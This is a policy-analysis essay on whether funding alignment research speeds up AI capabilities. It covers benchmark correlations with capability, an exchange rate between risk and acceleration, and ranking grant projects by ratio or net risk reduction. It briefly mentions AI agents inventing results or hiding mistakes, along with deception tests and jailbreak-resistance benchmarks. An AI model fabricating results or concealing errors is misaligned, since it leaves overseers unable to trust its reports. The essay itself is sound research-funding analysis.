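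This seems to have happened with Hyena, a model design that Poli and colleagues published in 2023. Most language models use a component called attention, which compares every word in the input with every other, so doubling the input's length roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. Hyena replaces attention with a method that needs less computation for long inputs. Guest and colleagues quote Hyena's designers as saying the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research.

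That acknowledgement is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show how much sooner more capable systems arrived. Many well-funded teams want models that can read longer documents. If one of them would have found an equally good design two months later, interpretability brought one component forward by two months and complete systems by less, because they also depend on data, chips and much else. Guest and colleagues similarly argue that so many people are deliberately trying to build more capable AI that accidental contributions from safety research may add little.

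Their argument is weaker where safety researchers study something that other engineers ignore, because the same discovery might not otherwise be made soon. An agency considering an interpretability project could ask what the team expects to publish. A tool that flags when a model is lying does little to help engineers design models, but a detailed account of how a model stores and retrieves information might help them a lot. Even Ngo, who harshly criticises most alignment research at AI companies, considers Anthropic's early interpretability work valuable science.

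### Diverted money and unintended publicity

Applicants can describe many improvements to a model as safety work. Guest and colleagues say funders find this hard to prevent because reasonable people disagree about whether a project mainly helps safety or capability, and because both kinds of work need the same computing power and skills. They think the problem is most likely in large programmes with broad aims, and worry about vague proposals for a "CERN for AI safety", modelled on Europe's shared physics laboratory.

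Ngo writes that in 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model that could browse the internet. Schulman argued that this counted as alignment because models that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but dropped the unreliable browsing. The story, which Ngo tells partly from memory, shows that an argument about honesty could attract safety researchers to work that led directly to a major product, though it doesn't prove that anyone was insincere.

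Safety grants diverted to capability research would be small by the industry's standards. If applicants diverted a tenth of the roughly $1.8 billion that foundations may give to AI safety in 2026, capability research would gain $180 million. At its rate of spending in the first half of the year, Anthropic alone spends that much on research and development in less than four days. The greater harm would probably be the loss of the safety research that the money was meant to fund. But a small team with a good idea can advance capabilities far out of proportion to its budget.

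The effect of publicity on capabilities is harder to trace. Anyone who argues that AI could cause a catastrophe also implies that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners decide to build it before someone less careful does. According to Guest and colleagues, concern about large-scale risk was part of the reason for founding OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ngo adds that Shane Legg gave talks about the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. If those companies would not otherwise exist, this effect may have been larger than any other described here. However, most of it is in the past. AI now gets so much attention that one more warning changes little, and investors already know that AI is powerful without seeing a deception test case.

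### Measuring safety and capability together

Researchers can measure a method's effect on a model more easily than they can measure publicity or investment. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend first measuring how much the method improves performance on its safety goal, such as detecting unusual inputs. They recommend then measuring its effect on general capability with a standard indicator, such as accuracy at classifying ordinary images. If both improve, the method may simply have made the model smarter, which could make it safer in some ways and more dangerous in others.

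Models are becoming more capable anyway, so a method should be judged by how much it improves safety beyond the normal trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that across existing models each extra percentage point of accuracy comes with 1.5 extra points of detection. If a method raises accuracy by 2 points and detection by 9, the trend accounts for 3 of those 9 points, and the other 6 are a safety improvement that greater capability would not have brought. If another method also raises detection by 9 points but raises accuracy by 6, the trend accounts for the whole gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted this relationship for real image classifiers and found that detection generally rose with accuracy, but that some methods improved detection without making models much more accurate.

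Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study the problems those models will have. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, made a similar argument when he was at OpenAI. Ngo cites a 2019 interview in which Amodei wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require better models, and that safety researchers can wait for other people to build the models they need.

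The two-step test has a serious gap because it ignores how a better product affects investment. RLHF could have passed with little change in standard capability scores and still have attracted billions of dollars. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post noted that text-davinci-003 was only slightly more accurate than text-davinci-002, and that this difference was a poor guide to how profitable each would be once hostile users had access to it. The agency therefore needs a separate estimate of a method's commercial value, and could start by asking whether an AI company would pay for it.

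### Which safety benchmarks track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea in *Safetywashing* to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can claim progress on safety just by training a larger model. Grant applicants face a similar temptation to present capability work as safety work.

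The team began by giving each model a single capability score. They took 27 base models, which had no chat training, and 26 chat models, and analysed the two groups separately. For each model they collected results on 12 tests of knowledge, language, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled every test to have the same average and spread, so that no test would dominate. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

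capability score = w₁ × (result on test 1) + w₂ × (result on test 2) + … + w₁₂ × (result on test 12)

The weights, w₁ to w₁₂, are the same for every model in a group. Among the chat models, this one score captured 71% of the variation in results. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, and a small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. They adjusted every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They also ran the comparison with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, for the 21 chat models where they could find or estimate it. For comparison, the capability tests had an average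 correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team counted any correlation below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | A model scores well if it… | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answers questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
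| MT-Bench | gives helpful replies in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids causing harm in text-based games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
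| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Around half the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. The study includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Both behaved like any other capability test. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table. They were more likely to echo the user's opinion, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

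A benchmark's research area was a poor guide to how closely its scores tracked capability. Calibration research, for example, studies how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds to the calibration error a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by answering more questions correctly, even if its calibration is no better. Tests of resistance to attack also varied. ANLI, an older set of deliberately difficult language questions, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, compared with −31.4% for human-written jailbreaks.

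The agency's instruction-following team would probably report gains on a benchmark such as MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena. The agency should ask how much of the gain would have come from switching to a newer model. The agency has no equivalent figure for the deception team, because Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including hidden behaviours and anomaly detection.

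These correlations come from comparing existing models, but a funder wants to know what effect a new method will have. More capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but a method could stop a model from repeating myths without improving anything else it does. A method for resisting jailbreaks might also make a model better at following complicated instructions, even though jailbreak resistance did not rise with capability in the study. Researchers can check by applying the method to one model and measuring safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep doing this, because once a benchmark becomes popular, the easiest way to get a better score is to use a more capable model.

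A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since a test that gave marks at random would have a correlation near zero. The figures are also rough because there were only 26 chat models. Even if those models were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about 0% to 70%. The sample is large enough to show that MT-Bench's correlation differs from those of the jailbreak tests, but not that it differs from Chatbot Arena's.

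Today's models are much stronger than the ones in the study, so the relationships it found may no longer hold. For example, if developers adopt a safeguard that works better on larger models, resistance to jailbreaks will start to rise with capability, and further research on it will be less urgent. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change. The agency should therefore ask applicants for results on current models.

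Later critics question the distinction between alignment and capability research. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, partly because people can reuse techniques for building safe systems to build less safe ones more cheaply. Ngo concludes that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. Ngo's best evidence comes from companies that were also building products, so it applies more to the instruction-following proposal than to test cases built with small deceptive models.

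### When AI systems do the research

In 2023, Guest and colleagues wrote that AI systems were already helping "to some extent" with AI development. AI systems now do much of the research at leading companies, so a method that makes these systems more reliable can speed up AI development directly, even before the method attracts customers or investors.

To illustrate the change with invented numbers, suppose it takes a year to develop the next model, and work by AI systems accounts for 5% of that time. An alignment method then makes those systems 10% faster, perhaps because they misunderstand fewer instructions. This shortens their part of the work by about 9%, which saves about 40 hours. If AI work accounts for 60% of the time instead, the same method saves about 480 hours. The saving would be smaller if only one company used the method or if developers would soon have found an equivalent.

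The instruction-following proposal now looks worse on this measure than it would have a few years ago. The deception proposal could also save research time. If a company can catch AI agents inventing results or hiding mistakes, it can let them work longer without a person checking them.

Speeding up research in general also speeds up safety research, and some people do alignment work for that reason. Ngo reports that Anthropic has pushed hard over the past year to automate alignment research. He objects that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capability research. He suggests that if people had tried this a few years earlier, they might have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Supporters, he says, expect the extra safety research to matter most if the two skills turn out to diverge.

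Ngo has a similar worry about scalable oversight. Methods for grading work that people cannot easily check would also let companies train models on harder tasks, and he thinks the lack of such methods may be the next obstacle to greater capability. Ren and colleagues had already noticed researchers using the term "scalable oversight" for techniques that improve performance in mathematics.

The agency can adapt the two-step test by including AI research among the capabilities it measures. It could ask a team to run the same AI agent on 50 small research tasks, half on safety and half on capability, with and without the new method. If the method helps the agent finish the safety tasks 20% faster and the capability tasks 5% faster, it favours safety. If the agent finishes both 20% faster, the team can still count the faster safety research as risk reduction, but the agency should count the faster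 capability research as capability uplift.

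## How much harm faster capability progress does

Risk reduction is counted in points and capability uplift in hours. Before the agency can subtract one from the other, it has to decide how many points of risk each hour of faster progress adds. That number is the *exchange rate*, written λ (the Greek letter lambda). It gives a project's *net risk reduction*:

net risk reduction = risk reduction − λ × capability uplift − any other expected harm

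The invented project described earlier lowers risk by 12 points and speeds up AI by 4 hours. If λ is 0.25 points per hour, the speed-up adds 1 point of risk, so the net reduction is 11 points.

### Every ranking assumes an exchange rate

Nobody knows λ, but a funder can't avoid assuming a value for it. Ranking projects by risk reduction alone amounts to setting λ to zero, while a funder that rejects anything that might speed up AI is treating λ as very large.

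Ranking by ratio also implies a view about how much harm faster progress does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agency can afford only one of two projects. The broad project lowers risk by 30 points and speeds up AI by 40 hours, a ratio of 0.75. The narrow project lowers risk by 10 points and speeds up AI by 2 hours, a ratio of 5, so it ranks first.

| λ (points per hour) | Net risk reduction, broad project | Net risk reduction, narrow project |
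|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 8.8 |
| 1 | −10 | 8 |

The narrow project always has the higher ratio, but it is the better choice only if λ is above about 0.53. An agency that picks it for its ratio is assuming that λ is at least that high.

λ is easier to judge in percentage points per year than in points per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and one percentage point is 10,000 points. If λ is 0.25, a year of acceleration adds 2,190 points, or about 0.22 percentage points of risk. If λ is 0.6, it adds about 0.53 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of acceleration would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is using a λ of about 1.1.

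### Why an hour might cost a lot

Safety methods, laws and inspection bodies take time to develop. If powerful systems arrive sooner and this work continues at the same pace, people will have weaker protection against them.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this idea with two competing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. The risk of disaster is zero while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold, and it grows with the distance above it.

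Suppose the threshold rises half as fast as capabilities do when firms race. If firms race one month's worth of progress past it, they must pause for two months before it catches up. They remain in danger throughout the pause, because the models they have already built are still above the threshold. Under these assumptions, an hour of capability uplift can add more than an hour of danger.

People with different plans agree that time is valuable. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace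 the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

The more worried person does not necessarily have the higher λ, because λ also depends on how much danger each extra hour of work removes. If removing most of the danger takes 15 years of extra work instead of two, each hour removes less than a seventh as much.

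The main objection is that extra time helps only if people use it well. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. But researchers may learn mostly by studying the newest models, and governments may not act until something goes wrong. A year of slower capability progress could then do little to improve safety.

### What a month is worth in Gan's model

The compute model by Gan, introduced earlier for its range of baseline risks, lets the rate of safety learning vary. It follows an AI company from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where AI outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Three quantities determine the danger along the way:

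- *State risk* is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up for as long as the company stays at that level.
- *Step risk* is the danger of training a stronger model. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes.
- *Safety knowledge* is what researchers have learned so far, and it reduces both kinds of risk at every later stage.

In simplified form:

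risk per month = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

At full speed, the company uses 5% of its compute for safety. A year of research at that level cuts all later risk by about 64%.

Slowing down therefore adds state risk, because the company spends longer at each level, but it also lets the company reach each level with more safety knowledge. For a small cut in capability research, Gan found that the benefit of the extra knowledge was more than five times the harm of the longer exposure. When Gan assumed safety research was only a tenth as productive, the harm was larger than the benefit. The two are equal when productivity is about 16% of the original assumption. So the model can produce a positive or a negative λ, depending on how productive safety research is.

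A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates that if racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe, slowing them all enough to add one month would raise the chance of avoiding it from 25% to about 27%. That corresponds to a λ of nearly 30 points per hour.

This figure is a scenario result, because its most important inputs are judgements. Gan took the 75%, and the judgement that strict safety rules would lower it to 40%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treated the drop to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, then set the productivity of safety research to match. The model's estimate of the value of time therefore depends on a guess about that value.

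Gan's main result is about safety research, with every new capability still arriving on its original date. As described earlier, moving compute from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The company puts more than a third of its compute into safety at first, then returns to 5% by the middle of the capability scale. If it instead uses a constant 15% for safety, with the same loss to customers, the risk falls only from 75% to 58%, because less of the research happens early, when it protects against everything that comes later.

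Gan also considered *capability spillovers*, where safety research speeds up AI as a side effect. In that test, each unit of compute spent on safety advances capability by the same amount as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. When the company raises safety from 5% to 14.5% of its compute, the spillover makes capability research about 2% faster. The chance of catastrophe is then 58.7%, compared with 58.1% without the spillover. The extra safety research lowers risk by about 17 percentage points, and the spillover offsets less than one point of that reduction.

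In the model, spillovers also give customers better AI sooner. A regulator who knew this in advance could ask customers to give up more compute for safety, lowering the risk by another 5.4 percentage points. The agency has no control over a company's compute, so for the agency a spillover is only harmful. The harm is small here only because Gan assumed that safety work is a fifth as good at advancing capability as work designed for that purpose. An alignment project that makes a much better product could have a far larger spillover.

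### Why an hour might cost almost nothing

A funder might ignore capability uplift because one project can hardly affect such a large industry. In Gan's model, a company that moves one more percentage point of its compute into capability research for the whole 18 months finishes about 80 hours sooner. For a company that spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI planned to in 2026, that point costs about $750 million over that period. At this rate, a team that diverted an entire $1 million grant to capability research would save about six minutes.

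Changing one company's speed may also have a limited effect on the others. In Gan's companion paper, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit of a common rule.

These are good reasons to expect a small uplift, but not to treat each hour of it as harmless. A funder that enters a project's uplift as six minutes and also lowers λ because the project is small counts its small size twice. The benefits of a single project are tiny too, which is why risk reduction is counted in millionths. With a λ of 30, six minutes of uplift would subtract 3 points, a tenth of the benefit of a 30-point project.

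Another argument for a λ near zero does concern the harm of each hour. Each new technology may carry a fixed danger, no matter when people develop it. The economist Charles Jones compares this to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger six times is equally dangerous in a minute or an hour. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speed makes no difference only if taking several risky steps at once is exactly as dangerous as taking them one after another. Speed adds risk if taking them at once is more dangerous, and reduces risk if it is less dangerous.

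However, the fixed-danger argument leaves out what people can learn between one step and the next. A company that has time to study its current AI model may train the next one more safely. Gan's model represents this learning as safety knowledge.

### Why speed might lower risk

λ could even be negative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that standing still is safe only if the world is already safe. If existing technology could destroy civilisation, some risk accumulates every year, and people can escape it only by reaching a safer stage. They express this by adding up risk over levels of technology:

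total risk = sum over all levels of (risk per year at that level × years spent there)

Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has to pass through a stage with a 1% risk of catastrophe a year. The total risk is about 18% if the stage lasts 20 years, but under 10% if it lasts 10. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth also brings strict safety policies sooner. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

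In one example from the 2024 version, the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and the world suddenly jumps ten years ahead, which raises the chance of long-term survival from 65% to about 65.7%. Spread over the ten years, this is equivalent to a λ of about −0.08.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI would leave people facing the dangers of synthetic biology without AI's help for longer. Advances in synthetic biology could one day allow anyone to cause a catastrophe, and an aligned superintelligence would probably help humanity avoid it.

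The difficulty for an alignment funder is that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result assumes all technology speeds up together, including the technology that protects people. A project that makes AI systems more capable speeds up only one part. They give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while separate safety measures improve with the calendar:

risk per year = level of technology ÷ (1 + years elapsed)²

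If technology grows with the square root of (1 + years elapsed), the chance of long-term survival is about 14%. If it grows as fast as (1 + years elapsed) or faster, the risk falls too slowly and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that bad policy could weaken or reverse the benefits they attribute to a wise response. They conclude that people worried about catastrophe should favour targeted measures that do little to slow technology in general. An alignment project with a high ratio of risk reduction to capability uplift fits that description.

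Another argument for speed is that some safety research needs stronger models. Research on AI debate, for example, could have started sooner if the larger models it needed had arrived sooner. But dangerous models would probably have arrived sooner too. This research gains time only if the gap between the first model worth studying and the first dangerous one gets longer. If both arrive a month earlier, the gap stays the same, and safety researchers whose work does not depend on new models lose a month.

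### Comparing the values

The table converts several assumptions to the same units. The rows for Gan show the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period, assuming a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Assumption | Added risk per year of acceleration (percentage points) | λ (points per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ten-year jump in all technology | −0.07 | −0.08 |
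| Each step is equally dangerous at any speed | 0 | 0 |
| Invented lower value | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Invented higher value | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| Gan, 10% chance of catastrophe | 6.2 | 7 |
| Gan, 25% chance | 15 | 17 |
| Gan, 75% chance | 35 | 40 |

Both invented values are low compared with Gan's. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a λ of 0.25 means that an extra year would remove only about a fiftieth of the danger, whereas Gan's inputs imply that it would remove more than half.

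An agency could still defend a low value of λ. Gan's year comes when AI can already automate much of its own development, and researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. An hour saved today may only make that period start an hour sooner. If the agency is unsure which view is right, λ should be an average weighted by how likely each view is. For example, a 5% chance that λ is 7 and a 95% chance that it is 0, meaning speed is harmless, give an average of 0.35.

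The choice of λ makes a large difference. A project that lowers risk by 30 points can speed up AI by up to 120 hours before it does more harm than good if λ is 0.25, but by just over four hours if λ is 7.

### Turning an action into hours

Even if the agency settled on a λ, it would still have to estimate how many hours a project saves, and the obvious guess can be badly wrong. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while continuing its other research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland reported that in the AI Futures Project's modelling the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though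 Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

Forecasters have used the project's models to estimate the effect of other ways to slow AI down:

| Action | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
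| The same 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| Wait 60 days before using each new model for AI research | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| Limit capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid self-improvement by AI |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock, and the compute limit estimate comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the research that produces the next one. Gould and Bostock explain that even the 60-day wait has a limited effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's work, so they are not independent evidence, and the uncertainty around the medians is wide.

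The same problem arises when a project speeds AI up. Suppose an alignment method lets a company start a training run six weeks early. If the agency counts all six weeks as capability uplift, it will enter 1,008 hours and deduct 252 points when λ is 0.25. But if the method brings dangerous capabilities forward by only two and a half days, the agency should enter 60 hours and deduct 15 points. The error might lead it to reject a project it would otherwise fund.

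The agency can also underestimate the harm. A method that makes AI systems slightly better at research may save only a few hours on each task, but it speeds up work on every later model. The agency should ask whether a project speeds up a single stage of development or the whole process, and whether the rest of the work would have continued anyway.

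## Ranking projects by ratio and where the ratio misleads

The agency can describe each proposal with three numbers: its cost, the points of risk it removes and the hours by which it speeds up AI. Guest and colleagues would have it start with the projects that remove the most risk per hour of speed-up. Their reasons justify considering the speed-up but not dividing by it, and a funder that is short of money can make serious mistakes by ranking projects that way.

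### The argument for the ratio

The argument has four steps:

1. Reducing large-scale risk and making AI more useful are different effects, and some projects do much more of one than of the other.
2. Companies already have strong reasons to make AI more useful, so they are more likely to neglect work that mainly reduces risk.
3. Making AI more useful can do harm, for example by bringing more capable systems forward.
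4. Public-interest funders should therefore favour work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness.

Some research reduces risk without increasing capabilities, but other research does both. Guest and colleagues give the example of AI debate, which its inventors proposed as a safety method in a paper that also described how it could make a system more accurate at classifying images. Capabilities work can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pretraining, an early stage of general training, makes models more robust as well as more accurate.

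Researchers can sometimes separate the effects by choosing a narrower goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy (being right), calibration (being only as confident as the evidence justifies) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true). Greater accuracy is a gain in capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of existing benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so the agency has to check each project for itself.

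The next section examines how far companies neglect risk reduction. Even if they neglect it badly, that is a reason to give a project less credit for work a company would have done anyway, and the agency already does this when it multiplies by the counterfactual share. If it also marks a safeguard down for making chatbots more popular, it penalises the project twice for the same fault. Usefulness is still a warning sign when the agency has no better estimate of what companies would do.

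Guest and colleagues put less weight on the possible harm. They expect that making AI more useful through alignment will often be beneficial on net. They also discuss the objection that alignment research may be easier later, when researchers can study more advanced systems and get help from them, so there is less reason to worry about the balance between safety and capability today. They reply that the balance will matter at some point. That is probably true, but it gives a funder little help in deciding what to fund this year.

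So the premises support crediting a grant only with what it changes and subtracting any harm, neither of which involves a ratio. Guest and colleagues' own closing advice is also closer to subtraction. They tell funders to ask how much a project would reduce accident and misuse risks, how much it would increase them, and whether anyone could prevent the increase.

### Five invented projects

The table below uses invented figures for five projects to show the difference between dividing and subtracting. The last two columns show net risk reduction per million dollars for two values of λ, the number of points of risk that each hour of faster progress adds.

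| Project | Cost ($m) | Risk reduction (points) | Capability uplift (hours) | Ratio | Net points per $m, λ = 0.25 | Net points per $m, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.40 |
| C | 10 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| D | 10 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.80 |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

If λ is 0.25, project B's 5 hours of uplift add 1.25 points of risk, which leaves 13.75 of its 15 points of risk reduction. Dividing by its cost of $5 million gives 2.75 points per million dollars.

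Ranking the projects by ratio gives the order E, A, B, C, D, while ranking them by net points per million dollars at the lower λ gives B, C, D, A, E. Project E drops from first to last because it achieves only half a point for $1 million. D rises from last to third because its 40 points outweigh the 20 that its uplift adds.

At the higher λ, D's 80 hours add 48 points of risk and its research removes only 40, so D raises risk by a net 8 points. The agency should then reject it even if the team offers to work for free.

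### Which ranking to use

The right order depends on what the agency is short of. Suppose it has $15 million and λ is 0.25. If it moves $1 million from a project that yields 0.49 points per million to one that yields 2.75, it gains about 2.3 points, whatever their ratios. It can keep improving its choice in this way until no project it has left out offers more per million than one it has chosen. When money is the limit, then, the agency should rank projects by

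net risk reduction ÷ cost

Under this rule, it funds B and C and gets 38.75 points. If it ranked projects by ratio, it would fund E, A and B, get 18 points and have $7 million left, too little to pay for C. Even if C's team could do seven-tenths of the project with that money, the total would be only about 35.5 points.

Now suppose that money is plentiful, but the agency has promised that its grants together will not speed up AI by more than 80 hours. Project D would use all 80 hours to remove 40 points, while the other four projects together would use about 26 hours to remove 49.5. Since hours are now scarce, the agency should rank projects by the ratio, which measures points removed per hour. It can do this without knowing λ, because net risk reduction per hour is the ratio minus λ, and subtracting the same number from every project leaves the order unchanged.

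Few funders make such a promise, but nearly all have a budget. A funder with both limits can use the money rule and raise λ above its true value until the chosen projects fit within the allowance. For example, raising λ from 0.25 to 1 moves the small project A ahead of C.

A little algebra shows how the two rankings are related:

net risk reduction per $m = hours of uplift per $m × (ratio − λ)

The part in brackets determines whether a project does any good, because a project reduces risk overall only if its ratio is higher than λ. The hours of uplift per million dollars then determine how much good it does. This doesn't make uplift desirable. The hours show a project's scale, because at a given ratio, a project with more hours of uplift also removes more risk. Project E has an excellent ratio but hardly any scale, so it scores 0.05 × 9.75, or 0.49. Project D has a poor ratio but a large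 scale, so it scores 8 × 0.25, or 2.

The best of the five invented projects therefore changes with λ:

| λ (points per hour) | Added risk per year of acceleration (percentage points) | Most net points per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Below 0.13 | D |
| 0.14 to 2 | 0.13 to 1.8 | B |
| 2 to 3.3 | 1.8 to 2.9 | A |
| 3.3 to 10 | 2.9 to 8.8 | E |
| Above 10 | Above 8.8 | None |

An agency doesn't need a precise value of λ to choose project B, because B is the best choice over a fourteenfold range of values. But if λ is 7, as the calculations from Gan's model implied for a 10% chance of catastrophe, only E does any net good. At the values of λ implied for higher chances of catastrophe, the agency should fund none of the five.

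The ratio is still useful because it shows how many people could agree to a project. Anyone who puts λ below 10 can support E, but only those who put it below 0.5 can support D. Such agreement helps a public body defend its grants, but it is a poor substitute for results. With λ at 0.25, matching project B would take about 28 projects like E, costing $28 million.

The money rule can also mislead when projects can't be partly funded. With $10 million, an agency working down the list would fund B, skip C and D as too expensive for the money left, and then fund A and E, for a total of 18 points. Funding only C would give it 25. If there are only a few large proposals, the agency should compare combinations of projects that fit the budget.

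### When the uplift is close to zero

When a project's uplift is close to zero, a small error in it can greatly change the project's rank by ratio. Project E's uplift is 0.05 hours, or three minutes. If the true figure is 30 minutes, its ratio falls from 10 to 1 and it drops from first place to fourth. With λ at 0.25, its net risk reduction per million dollars falls only from 0.49 to 0.38 points.

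Nobody can tell whether a project speeds up AI by three minutes or 30. Estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI differed by a factor of 13, even though RLHF is among the most closely studied alignment techniques. Conjecture quotes, and disputes, Christiano's view that the incidental capability progress from safety research is usually a small part of the total. If he is right, the ratio's denominator, capability uplift, is small for most alignment projects, and a ranking by ratio will mostly reflect errors in estimating it. Among a hundred similar proposals, the top-ranked would tend to be those whose uplift the agency had underestimated.

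The ratio also misleads when uplift is uncertain, because averaging the possible ratios overstates a project's value. Suppose a project removes 10 points and is equally likely to speed up AI by 1 hour or by 19 hours. Its ratio is 10 in one case and about 0.5 in the other, for an average of 5.3. But its average uplift is 10 hours, and 10 points divided by 10 hours is 1. Averaging the ratios therefore makes the project look about five times better than averaging the hours first. The gap grows with the uncertainty. If the estimate of uplift follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of its median, averaging the ratios inflates the result about sevenfold. Subtraction avoids the problem because the expected harm is λ times the average uplift.

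The ratio does not work for projects that slow AI down. Suppose a project removes 4 points of risk and delays more capable systems by an hour. Both effects reduce risk if λ is positive, yet the ratio is 4 / −1 = −4, which puts the project at the bottom of the list. A project that adds 4 points of risk and causes the same delay gets a ratio of −4 / −1 = 4, equal to project A's.

A funder that wants to keep using ratios could set a minimum for the denominator. If it treats any uplift below one hour as one hour, E's ratio becomes 0.5, the same as D's. But the minimum is arbitrary, and a funder that has to choose one might as well choose a λ and subtract.

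### Avoiding capability uplift altogether

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend improving what they call a safety-capabilities ratio, but they suggest that cautious researchers follow a stricter policy and aim for no general improvement in capability. They argue that greater capability can help or harm safety, so research that doesn't change it has a clearer effect on safety. They add that capability research is obviously not neglected.

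Among the five invented projects, only E comes close to meeting this standard. If λ is 0.25, an agency that funded only E would give up more than 60 points of net risk reduction to avoid 106 hours of acceleration. The net figure already subtracts the risk those hours would add, which is less than 27 points, so the policy would forgo a lot of net risk reduction unless λ is much higher.

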